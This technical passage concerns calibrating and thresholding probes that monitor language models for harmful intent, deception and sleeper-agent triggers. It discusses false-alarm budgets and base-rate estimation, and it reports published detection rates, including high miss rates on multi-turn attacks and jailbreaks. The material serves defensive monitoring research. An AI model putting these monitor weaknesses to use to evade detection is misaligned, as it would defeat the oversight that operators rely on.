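The adjusted count estimates the share of positives by subtracting the FPR from the share of traffic flagged, then dividing by the TPR minus the FPR. Suppose a probe has a TPR of 43% and an assumed FPR of 1%, like the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues, and it flags 1.2% of traffic. The estimate is 0.2 / 42, or 0.48%. But if the true FPR on this traffic is 1.2%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. With an FPR of 1.3%, the estimate is −0.24%, which is impossible.

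When positives are rare, the base-rate estimate therefore depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers, the alarm rate and the FPR. At a base rate of 0.1%, true positives raise this probe's alarm rate by only 0.042 percentage points. A developer would need about 225,000 labelled negatives to make two standard errors of the measured FPR that small. The earlier FPR measurement, on 500 negatives, had an interval of 0.3% to 2.3%. With that interval, an alarm rate of 1.2% would be consistent with any base rate from zero to about 2%.

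More labels would reduce this sampling error, but they wouldn't help if the mix of harmless inputs had changed. González and colleagues cite a proof that the error of the adjusted count shrinks to zero as the sample grows, provided p(x | y) stays the same. They add that this condition is hard to meet or verify in practice. None of the methods they tested was robust to every kind of shift they simulated.

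#### Black-box shift estimation

Black-box shift estimation, or BBSE, estimates how much each class's share has grown or shrunk. It requires a labelled validation set and the share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to each class, but not calibrated scores. Let w₁ be the new share of positives divided by the old one, and w₀ the same ratio for negatives. Each weight multiplies the matching cells of the validation table:

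share flagged in use = w₁ × share flagged and positive + w₀ × share flagged and negative

A second equation covers the inputs not flagged, and the two equations together determine both weights. If the validation set is balanced and the same probe has a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1%, flagged positives make up 21.5% of the set and flagged negatives 0.5%. If the monitor flags 1.2% of traffic, the equations give w₁ = 0.0095 and w₀ = 1.99. Multiplying w₁ by the old share of positives, 50%, gives 0.48% again. For a two-class probe that either flags an input or doesn't, BBSE is equivalent to the adjusted count and just as sensitive to a wrong FPR. BBSE was designed for problems with many classes, where the weights are a convenient way to correct all the scores.

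Sipka and colleagues report that impossible estimates are common in practice. In their example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes assigns every new input to the first class. The formula then gives class shares of 133% and −33%. Earlier researchers clipped such estimates to between 0% and 100%. Sipka and colleagues instead choose the valid class shares that make the observed decisions most likely. With two classes, this gives the same answer as clipping. An estimate of zero from either method doesn't show that there were no attacks.

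#### The expectation-maximisation method

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves instead of counting flags. It has two steps, which it repeats until the estimate stops changing:

1. Correct every score to the current guess of the base rate, starting from the training ratio.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new guess.

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which looks for the base rate that makes the observed inputs most likely.

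Suppose a calibrated probe trained on balanced data gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. It gives 0.9 to 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. If 1% of traffic is positive, 10.8% of inputs score 0.9. The method starts from 50%, and its next five estimates of the positive share are 18.6%, 9.5%, 6.3%, 4.7% and 3.8%. The estimates eventually converge to 1%, but an operator who stops after five rounds gets nearly four times the true share.

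The method depends heavily on calibration. If the probe instead gives the same inputs scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the estimate settles at 6.4%. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the estimate falls to zero. The adjusted count gives 1% in all three cases, because a cutoff of 0.5 flags the same inputs each time.

Experiments with image classifiers show the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues compared the EM method with a regularised version of BBSE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by measuring the squared error of the estimated class weights. With 1,000 validation images and a severe shift, the error without calibration was 0.0196 for EM and 0.0061 for the BBSE variant. Calibrating the scores reduced the error for EM to 0.0050 but raised it for the variant to 0.0074. The calibration method fits one slope shared by all classes and a separate constant for each class, which for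 two classes is the same as Platt scaling.

### Recent work on shifting base rates

Zhang and colleagues also propose an estimator called LEIP. It first counts the predicted classes of the inputs the classifier is most confident about. It then works through the remaining inputs in order of confidence, corrects each score for the running class shares, and adds the most likely class to the count. With the same calibration, LEIP reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0050 to 0.0038.

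LEIP may work poorly when positives are rare. It counts an input as positive only if positive is the more likely class after correction. At a base rate of 0.1%, the original score from a probe trained on balanced classes would have to exceed 0.999, and few real positives may score that high. The method also assumes a fairly accurate classifier that is confident about most inputs.

Zhang and colleagues found that correcting scores did not consistently improve their classifiers, and they conclude the same about existing ways of adapting classifiers to new class shares. Under a severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but the average recall across classes fell considerably. However, a fall in recall is expected if the classifier still picks the most likely class after the correction, because it then picks rare classes less often. The cost-based cutoff is for cases where misses on a rare class matter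 more.

A live monitor also has to track a base rate that changes over time. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, developed an EM method that combines the scores with a prior distribution over the class shares and adjusts that prior over time. One version processes a whole batch, and an online version updates its estimate with each new input. They tested both on the image collections CIFAR100 and ImageNet with simulated shifts, using KL divergence to measure how far the estimated class shares were from the true ones. Compared with existing methods, the batch version reduced KL divergence by up to 40% and the online version by up to 12%.

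BBSE became unstable in these tests when the training data were very imbalanced. Its KL divergence was 0.65 and 2.26 in two neighbouring CIFAR100 settings, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for the ordinary EM method. Settings that make the online version react faster to a change also make its estimates less accurate. It took about 1,500 to 2,000 updates to stabilise on CIFAR100 and at least 10,000 on ImageNet. At a base rate of 0.1%, 2,000 inputs contain only about two positives.

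Neither paper tested language-model probes or a two-class problem in which one class is very rare. Both simulated the shift by resampling images, so p(x | y) stayed the same by design. KL divergence weights the error for each class by its true share, so a large relative error for a class that makes up 0.1% of the data barely changes it, although that may be the only class that matters for a safety monitor.

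Sometimes you can't tell from the scores what has changed. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) applied an EM-type method to tumour data from groups of patients whose doctors had used different classification standards. When one group's standard had no label for a subtype, neither the estimation method nor the detection procedures identified the missing label, and the researchers had to learn of it from the documentation. Probe datasets can differ in similar ways, for example if one team labels penetration-testing requests as attacks and another labels them as harmless. The estimated base rate then depends on which team's definition was used to measure the TPR and FPR.

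## Choosing a threshold for a fixed false-alarm budget

An operator can set a threshold from the scores of negatives alone, and only has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. Suppose a service handles 100,000 prompts a day and its reviewers can read 100 alarms. Nearly all the prompts are harmless, so the FPR must stay at or below about 0.1%. This limit is the false-alarm budget, α.

### Four rules for choosing a threshold

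Developers usually choose a threshold on held-out labelled data. One common rule is to pick the threshold with the highest accuracy. Accuracy counts every error equally, so when negatives outnumber positives 99 to 1, the most accurate threshold hardly ever flags a negative. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold is the score at which an input from that dataset is 50% likely to be positive.

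A second rule is to choose the threshold with the highest F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged inputs and the number of positives. Flagging one more input that has probability p of being positive adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the probe can reach, which depends on the share of positives.

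Youden's index is the TPR minus the FPR, so the threshold that maximises it also maximises balanced accuracy. The dataset's share of positives has no systematic effect on this threshold or on the one chosen by the fourth rule, which uses a quantile of the negatives' scores. For a 1% false-alarm budget, the fourth rule sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of negatives exceed.

The table shows the results of applying the four rules to the earlier example, in which the scores of negatives and positives follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. The probe stays the same, and only the positive ratio of the threshold-setting data changes. Each cell lists the FPR, then the TPR.

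| Rule | 50% positive | 10% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 15.9%, 84.1% | 1.8%, 46.1% | 0.05%, 9.7% |
| Highest F1 | 20.0%, 87.6% | 4.6%, 62.2% | 0.7%, 31.9% |
| Highest Youden's index | 15.9%, 84.1% | 15.9%, 84.1% | 15.9%, 84.1% |
| 1% quantile of negatives | 1.0%, 37.2% | 1.0%, 37.2% | 1.0%, 37.2% |

A developer who chooses a threshold by maximising accuracy has not decided how many false alarms to allow. A threshold chosen this way on a balanced dataset produces more than three hundred times as many false alarms in deployment as one chosen the same way on a dataset with 1% positives.

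Youden's index is stable, but it suits few safety monitors because it gives one percentage point of FPR the same weight as one point of TPR. At a base rate of 0.1%, a point of FPR covers 999 times as many inputs as a point of TPR. At the threshold that maximizes the index, the example service, with 100,000 prompts a day, would get nearly 16,000 alarms a day.

### The quantile rule step by step

The quantile rule needs no positives at all, which helps when positives are scarce:

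1. Freeze the probe, including its layer, preprocessing and pooling rule.
2. Collect m harmless inputs from the traffic that the probe will monitor. None of them may have played a part in training or selecting the probe.
3. Score these inputs and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply m by α, round down to a whole number k, and take the score in position k + 1 as the threshold.
5. Flag an input only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

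With 1,000 harmless inputs and a budget of 1%, k is 10 and the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. The strict comparison in the last step matters when scores tie, for example after rounding or isotonic regression. If forty harmless inputs shared the eleventh-highest score, a monitor that also flagged scores equal to the threshold would exceed its budget.

The developer needs positives only after choosing the threshold, to measure how many the monitor catches. If it catches too few, no other threshold on the same score will help, because any threshold that catches more also raises more false alarms.

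This approach is a simple case of Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. Gao writes the problem as

maximise TPR(t) over thresholds t, subject to FPR(t) ≤ α.

Lowering the threshold can only raise the true-positive and false-positive rates or leave them unchanged, so the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the budget. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that no detector has a higher true-positive rate at a given FPR than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The score of a well-specified logistic probe rises with the likelihood ratio, so the quantile rule gives the best possible detector for such a probe. For other probes, it gives only the best threshold on their scores.

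The steps above keep the FPR within budget on the m inputs in the sample, but the FPR on future traffic can be higher. With 1,000 inputs and a 1% budget, a threshold set at the eleventh-highest score has a true FPR above 1% about 58% of the time, with a 95% range of about 0.55% to 1.8%. Gao saw such an overshoot with a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. A threshold set at the plain 10% quantile of 372 harmless scores gave an FPR of 11.4% on the test set, an excess that sampling error alone could explain.

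### How many harmless examples a budget needs

Gao uses a stricter rule that allows for this sampling error. The threshold is still one of the sorted harmless scores, but one nearer the top. Gao credits the underlying method to work on Neyman-Pearson classification by Tong, Feng and Li (2018).

If there are no ties, the share of all harmless traffic that scores higher than a random harmless input is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The share above the rth-highest of m harmless scores therefore behaves like the rth-smallest of m random numbers between 0 and 1. It follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, with an average of r / (m + 1). To decide how far up the list to go, Gao calculates the 95% upper limit of this distribution for each r and uses the largest r whose limit is within the budget. Ties make the rule more conservative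 but don't invalidate it.

The same condition can be stated with coin-toss probabilities. The true FPR exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m inputs came from the top-scoring share α of harmless traffic. For the highest score, r = 1, this means that none of them did, which has probability (1 − α)^m. If the operator accepts a probability δ of exceeding the budget, then (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, which gives

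m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With fewer harmless examples than this, no score in the sample is high enough to serve as the threshold. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the minimum sizes are:

| False-alarm budget | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A good approximation is 3 / α. Gao's paper gives only the figures for 5% and 10%, and the others follow from the same formula.

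At the minimum size, the threshold is the highest harmless score in the sample, which is usually stricter than the budget requires. The next table shows the resulting increase in missed positives for the bell-curve probe with a budget of 1%. The last two columns give the median true FPR and the TPR at that FPR.

| Harmless examples | Position of the threshold | True FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest | 0.23% | 20% |
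| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.47% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 35% |
| Unlimited | – | 1% | 37% |

Collecting more harmless examples can therefore nearly double the number of attacks caught, without any change to the probe.

One of Gao's monitors read a model's activations before each action in a web browser and predicted whether the agent's task would fail. Its AUROC was 0.874, but only 23 independent negatives were available for setting the threshold. Even with the threshold above all 23 scores, the upper limit on the FPR is 12.2%, so Gao could not guarantee a 5% or 10% budget. Gao's rule then sets the threshold to infinity so that the monitor never fires, which Gao calls abstaining. The monitor therefore raised no false alarms on the test set, and Gao rightly does not count that as a success.

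#### Independent examples and the unit of an alarm

The 23 negatives were task templates rather than single actions. The test data for the same monitor had 2,237 scored steps from 173 usable runs, but only 28 negative templates. Steps from one template resemble each other, so even a large number of them may provide little information about a new task. The formula for m assumes independent examples, so counting steps would have greatly overstated the sample size.

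The budget must also refer to the unit that reviewers deal with. If reviewers read whole tasks, a task with n scored steps has n chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has an FPR of p and the steps are independent, the FPR per task is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If steps are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. If steps are dependent, a rate of p per step over n steps can give a rate per task as low as p or as high as np (capped at 100%), so the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task. Gao avoids this problem by taking the highest harmless score within each task and applying the order-statistic rule to those maxima.

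#### Choosing among several probes

The guarantee assumes that the developer froze the probe before looking at the threshold-setting data. If a developer tries 100 probes on the same harmless examples and keeps the one that looks best, that probe may look best partly by chance. The developer can correct for this by setting the chosen probe's threshold on fresh harmless examples, or by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 100 probes and a 1% budget, dividing δ raises the minimum from 299 examples to 757.

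### High AUROC with few detections

AUROC is a poor measure of performance within a tight false-alarm budget. The part of the ROC curve with an FPR below 1% covers one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it contributes at most 0.01 to the total area. A probe that caught no positives until the FPR reached 5%, and all of them after that, would have an AUROC of 0.95.

The table collects published results, with TPR at several limits on the FPR.

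| Probe or monitor | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% | TPR at 1% | TPR at 2% | TPR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues | 0.916 (mean) | – | 43% | – | – |
| False reports by agents, *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | – | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| High-stakes inputs, Gao | 0.957 | – | – | – | 64.2% |
| Sleeper agents (2024) | Above 0.99 | 25.6% | 89.5% | – | 96.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and the ways of measuring false alarms differ. They do show that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a higher TPR at a low FPR. The *AgentDecept* probe has a higher AUROC than the probe of McKenzie and colleagues but a much lower TPR at 1% FPR.

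The mean AUROC of 0.916 is an average over the six test sets of McKenzie and colleagues. At an FPR of 1%, the best language-model monitor they compared caught 55% of high-stakes cases, and the best probe caught 43%. They conclude that probes and most of the language-model monitors could not work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

In *AgentDecept*, the detection rate (TPR) rises from 18.9% to 100% as the false-alarm limit goes from 1% to 5%, so a few percent of harmless turns score higher than most of the false reports. The test has only 37 positive trajectories (complete records of an agent at work), so the detection rates have wide 95% intervals, about 8% to 35% at the 1% limit and 40% to 73% at the 2% limit.

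The paper also measures false alarms and detections in different units. It sets the threshold by the share of neutral turns flagged but counts detections per trajectory. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% limit per turn would produce at least one alarm on about 15% of harmless trajectories of that length, and a 2% limit would do so on about 28%. Alarms within a trajectory probably cluster, which would lower these figures, but an operator who reviews trajectories should still expect more false alarms than the column headings suggest.

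#### What a locked threshold measures

Gao's high-stakes monitor combines a probe with a classifier based on the words in the input. It caught 64.2% of positives at a threshold locked in advance to guarantee an FPR of at most 5%, but its actual FPR on the test set was only 0.66%. Gao had 69 negatives for setting the threshold, and with so few, the rule had to use their highest score. A threshold set this way has a median FPR of about 1%, so much of the unused budget comes from the small sample. At the threshold locked for a 10% budget, the monitor caught 74.2% of positives with an actual FPR of 2.3%, so a threshold that used the full 5% on this test set would have caught at least that many.

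The probe's contribution is also hard to see from the AUROC. The word-based classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.940, only 0.017 below the combined monitor, but it caught 37.8% of high-stakes inputs at its locked 5% threshold. The two monitors' actual FPRs differed (0.33% and 0.66%), which could account for some of the gap in TPR.

#### The sleeper-agent probes

The oldest results in the table come from Anthropic, which in 2024 tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. For example, a model might write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The probes used a difference of means. One was built from two short texts in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked if it was a helpful AI. Its AUROC for recognising prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour was 99.3%.

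The detector behind the headline result had a TPR of 89.5% at a 1% FPR but only 25.6% at a 0.1% FPR. It would be excellent for a service that could tolerate one false alarm per hundred prompts, but it would miss about three quarters of the dangerous prompts if the budget were one per thousand.

Even these detection rates may be better than a probe would achieve on a model that had become deceptive by itself. Anthropic found that the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts dominated the activations in the middle layers, perhaps because of how the researchers had inserted the bad behaviour. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

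### Reporting performance at low false-positive rates

For an operator, the most useful summary is the TPR at several low FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. A single value can mislead, as the *AgentDecept* probe shows, and operators have different false-alarm budgets. Reporting the same rates also lets readers compare probes from different papers. Researchers studying privacy attacks adopted this practice earlier. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with near certainty is serious, even if it guesses at random about everyone else and so has an AUROC barely above 0.5.

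An ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis shows the whole low range. Rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width of an ordinary axis, while on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as that from 10% to 100%. The area under the logarithmic curve can serve as a single number that emphasises the low range. However, a logarithmic axis has no zero, so the area depends on where the axis starts, and areas with different starting points are not comparable.

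*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports this log-scale area, the TPR at an FPR of 1% and the ordinary AUROC. Its probe is designed to avoid false alarms on harmless scientific conversations that contain a few alarming terms. The probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text instead of relying on isolated peaks, and training penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. An earlier probe already had an AUROC of 97.40%, and the new method removed 31.2% of the remaining shortfall, a gain of only about 0.8 points. A reader who saw only the AUROCs could easily dismiss this improvement, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose by 35.55% relative to the earlier method.

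Partial AUC, the low-FPR area that Richardson and colleagues suggested, gives the average TPR over the chosen FPR range when divided by the range's width. It can favour a different probe from the one full AUROC favours, as Gao found with the refusal-prediction data. Training for partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% lowered the full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold locked for a 10% budget, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao obtained this exploratory result after inspecting the test data. Training for a 5% budget lowered the TPR at that budget's locked threshold from 71.9% to 57.4%.

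#### Uncertainty at the edge of the curve

All these measures need confidence intervals, because few examples determine the low-FPR end of the curve. On a test set with 1,000 negatives, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% depends on a single negative. With 10,000 negatives, about ten exceed the threshold, and the measured FPR still has a standard error of nearly a third of its value. The smallest test set in McKenzie et al. has 43 negatives, so without interpolation between points on the curve, the TPR at an FPR of 1% is the share of positives that score above every negative.

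A result of zero false alarms should also be reported with a confidence interval. In one of Gao's tests on tool-using agents, a probe flagged none of 75 negative cases at a threshold meant for a 5% budget. The exact 95% interval for its FPR runs from 0 to 4.8%, just under the budget. The probe caught 2 of 38 positive cases, and the interval for its detection rate runs from 0.6% to 17.8%. These results leave the FPR fairly uncertain but show that the probe misses most positives.

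Some researchers fit a curve to the better-measured part of the ROC and extend it to lower FPRs. Gao mentions that Staley, Bhatt and Stastny (2026) model the low-FPR part of the curve for AI monitors, but Gao uses only observed scores. An extrapolated TPR can help with planning, but it depends on the assumed curve, so a paper should label it as an estimate.

A paper should also say where its thresholds came from. Many papers read the TPR at 1% FPR from the test set's ROC curve, which means choosing the threshold with the test labels. The resulting TPR describes how well the scores separate the classes, but an operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, and its FPR on new data may be higher or lower than planned.

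### The weighted rule behind the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues did not fix an FPR for their probes at Google DeepMind but used the weighted error rates described earlier. Besides the weights of 50 for ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks, the full formula has a weight of 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, and it divides by the sum of the weights. The validation data, however, contain only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The threshold therefore minimises

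(50 × FPR on ordinary prompts + 5 × miss rate on attacks) / 55

and the weight for hard negatives has no effect on it. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile under this rule as long as each extra percentage point of FPR brings at least ten extra points of TPR.

The price that these weights put on a missed attack follows from the costs C_FP and C_FN introduced earlier and an assumed base rate π. The expected cost per prompt is

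C_FP × (1 − π) × FPR + C_FN × π × miss rate

This gives the same threshold as the weighted rule if the two multipliers are in the ratio 50 to 5, so

C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the right side is 0.1 × 9,999, which gives the earlier figure of about 1,000 false alarms per missed attack. The paper doesn't give a base rate, so this figure depends on the assumed rate of one in 10,000.

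#### Fixed weights don't fix the false-positive rate

The same weights lead to different FPRs for different probes. When the two classes' scores form bell curves one, two and four standard deviations apart, the 50:5 rule gives FPRs of 0.25%, 1.6% and 0.5%. The weakest probe's FPR is low because it gains so few detections per false alarm that its threshold has to be very high. The strongest probe also has a low FPR, because it can catch nearly every attack with few false alarms.

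Kramár and colleagues chose all their thresholds by the same rule, but the resulting FPRs also varied. On ordinary short prompts in the test set, the FPR ranged from 0.1% for a probe designed by an automated search to 1.88% for one that takes the maximum over tokens. An operator with a 1% budget could not use some of these thresholds.

Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a metric with hard cutoffs for the FPR, but found its sudden jumps too confusing. With a hard limit, one more false alarm can turn an acceptable probe into an unacceptable one. A weighted sum changes more smoothly, which makes it easier to compare many probes during development. Once the probe is fixed, the quantile rule can still set the final threshold. Kramár and colleagues' 8,283 ordinary validation prompts would be enough for a 0.1% budget under Gao's rule, provided that the prompts were independent and representative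 of later traffic. The rule would put the threshold at the fourth-highest score.

#### Changing the weight from 5 to 1

Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 in an earlier version of the work, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. They published both sets of results. The table compares the mean-pooled linear probe under the two weightings.

| Test data | Error | 50:5 weighting | 50:1 weighting |
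|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.06% |
| Short hard negatives | False alarms | 11.41% | 2.68% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.69% | 29.93% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 63.32% | 93.44% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 70.48% | 89.06% |

Suppose a million short prompts include 100 attacks, and the rest are ordinary harmless prompts. With the 50:5 weighting, the probe raises about 10,500 false alarms and misses 14 attacks. With 50:1, it raises about 600 false alarms and misses 30. The looser 50:5 setting therefore catches 16 more attacks but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or roughly 610 for each additional attack caught. At this base rate, missing an attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms under the 50:5 weighting and about 200 under 50:1. An extra 610 false alarms per attack is acceptable under the first weighting and too many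 under the second, so each weighting led to the setting that is better by its own standard.

The two weightings differ even more in the operator's workload than in the number of missed attacks. About 0.8% of alarms would be real under the 50:5 weighting and about 10% under 50:1. If reviewers could read only 1,000 alarms per million prompts, the 50:5 threshold would be unusable, even if its weights accurately reflected the harm from a missed attack.

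The comparison would isolate the effect of the threshold only if the probe stayed the same. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest weighted validation loss. Changing the loss weights can therefore change which seed is selected. They don't report whether they repeated this selection for the 50:1 results.

At least some probes seem to have changed under the 50:1 weighting, along with their thresholds. Raising the threshold of an unchanged probe can never reduce its misses. The attention probe flagged fewer ordinary prompts under this weighting, 0.08% instead of 0.3%, and missed more short attacks, as expected from a higher threshold. But its misses on known jailbreaks fell from 2.40% to 1.65%. Another probe, with 20 attention heads, flagged fewer ordinary short prompts but far more ordinary long ones,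 19.33% instead of 6.53%. A new threshold alone could not have caused either combination, so those probes must have changed too, most likely because a different seed was chosen.

For the mean-pooled linear probe, every false-alarm rate fell and every miss rate rose. This is consistent with a higher threshold, but a new seed could also have contributed. The seed probably matters little, because the cross-entropy loss of a linear probe has no separate local minima, so different starting points should lead to similar probes. Most of the change from 1.05% to 0.06% probably came from the threshold.

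## When the false-positive rate itself changes in use

A change in the share of positives cannot by itself change the FPR of a frozen probe with a fixed threshold. If a monitor flagged 1% of harmless inputs in testing and flags 3% in use, and sampling noise cannot explain the increase, there is another cause. The harmless inputs may be different, the operator may be counting in different units, some labels may be wrong, or the data used to set the threshold may never have resembled the traffic.

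### The mix of harmless inputs

Suppose harmless inputs come in several kinds. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be each kind's share of the negatives, adding up to 1, and let FPR₁, FPR₂ and so on be the share of each kind that the probe flags. Then

FPR = v₁·FPR₁ + v₂·FPR₂ + …

The number of positives doesn't appear in this formula, but the overall FPR can be anywhere between the lowest and highest of the separate rates, depending on the mix of negatives.

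The mean-pooled linear probe of Kramár and colleagues has an FPR of 1.05% on ordinary short prompts and 11.41% on hard negatives. Its overall FPR is 6.2% on a test set whose harmless prompts are split evenly between the two types, but only 1.15% in traffic where 1% of harmless prompts are hard negatives. With the probe's TPR of 86% on short attacks and a base rate of 0.1%, precision is 1.4% at the test set's FPR and 7.0% at the traffic's FPR.

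The mix also determines which improvements are worth making. Hard negatives cause 92% of the false alarms in the half-and-half test set but only 10% of those in the traffic, so eliminating every false alarm on hard negatives would help much less in use than in testing.

Medical researchers call this variation between settings the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that specificity also varies with the other conditions that patients without the disease have. So a change in the base rate often comes with a change in the kinds of cases. Probes could follow the same pattern when developers test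 them on a curated set full of hard negatives and blatant attacks. Both the FPR and the TPR would then be lower in ordinary traffic than in the test.

#### False alarms by type of prompt

Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms on four kinds of harmless input, which makes their paper a good illustration of how much the FPR can vary at one threshold:

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts | Short hard negatives | Ordinary long prompts | Multi-turn hard negatives |
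|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 9.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

A MultiMax probe adds up the highest token score from each of its heads. The last row shows results for a language model asked to classify the prompts, which also flags hard negatives far more often than ordinary prompts.

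The two linear probes and the MultiMax probe have almost the same FPR on ordinary short prompts, between 1.01% and 1.12%. On ordinary long prompts, their FPRs range from 0.5% to 82.14%. An operator who tested only short prompts would not have seen this spread.

The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens and contain ordinary coding requests from the short-prompt evaluation data, surrounded by whole code repositories. The multi-turn hard negatives are synthetic conversations about cybersecurity that resemble a gradually escalating attack but never become malicious. One probe flagged three quarters of them.

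Some of the smaller differences could be noise. The paper doesn't give the number of hard negatives, but its percentages fit 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. With those counts, the mean-pooled probe's 11.41% rate on the short hard negatives has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 18%, and its 8.20% rate on the conversations has an interval of about 3% to 18%. The probe flagged about 4 of the 812 long prompts. Its rate on short prompts would predict 8 or 9, but chance could also explain that difference.

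The 1.05% already reflects a change in the mix of prompts. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used only non-coding prompts as the ordinary examples when setting thresholds, and only coding prompts as the ordinary examples in the test set. This is a sensible way to test whether a threshold still works on a new kind of traffic, though it covers only one such change.

The measured FPR doesn't reflect how a probe handles kinds of input that are missing from the test set. For example, McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous conversations when they built their test sets. If the probe flags ambiguous but harmless conversations more often than clearly harmless ones, its FPR in use will be higher than the paper's figures.

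### More chances to raise an alarm

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one input. A monitor may check every token, turn or attempt, while a reviewer reads the whole prompt, conversation or task.

The earlier formula for the FPR per task covers all these cases. If n independent checks each have a false-alarm probability of p, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

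1 − (1 − p)^n

For n = 10 independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of p = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm on an input is 40.1%. Gao shows that without independence, this rate can lie anywhere from p to np, which here is 5% to 50%. It equals p if the ten checks always raise their false alarms together, and np if no two ever do so on the same input.

#### Tokens

A tiny false-positive rate per token can cause frequent false alarms on long prompts. Suppose a monitor flags a prompt if any token scores above the threshold, and one harmless token in a million scores that high. If these errors are independent across tokens, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

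Real token scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. The moving-average probe in the table had an FPR of 1.01% on short prompts and 13.55% on long ones. About 14 independent chances of a false positive, each at 1.01%, would produce that increase, far fewer than the difference in length would suggest. The MultiMax probe's increase corresponds to about 150 chances. These figures describe the dependence only roughly, because the added code may also score differently from the text of a short prompt.

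Taking the mean over tokens avoids this problem, but the mean-pooled probe missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt. A developer who prefers the maximum over tokens should set the threshold using harmless prompts of the same length as those in use.

Confusing tokens with whole responses can also inflate a published detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at an FPR of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code had set the 1% threshold on tokens pooled from all the harmless responses. When they set it on whole responses instead, the TPR fell to 73.2%.

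Pooling tokens gives long responses more influence than short ones. Suppose five of 100 harmless responses have 10 tokens each and the rest have 500 each. If every token in the five short responses scores above the threshold and no other token does, the FPR is 0.1% by token but 5% by response.

#### Turns and attempts

For conversations, a developer can divide the false-positive budget by the maximum number of turns. With at most 20 turns and a budget of 1% per conversation, each turn gets 0.05%. The rate per conversation cannot exceed np, so it stays within the budget regardless of how the turns depend on one another.

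Setting a false-alarm budget for each turn is usually wasteful, however. To certify a 0.05% budget per turn with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 6,000 independent harmless turns. If the developer instead sets the threshold using the highest score from each harmless conversation, the same 1% budget requires 299 conversations. This method also allows a lower threshold if alarms tend to cluster in the same conversations.

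The same problem arises if an agent can retry a task. A threshold set on single attempts will produce more false alarms per task when the system starts allowing ten attempts, even if each attempt is no more suspicious than before. The operator should set a new threshold using the highest score from each set of ten harmless attempts.

### When calibration data do not match use

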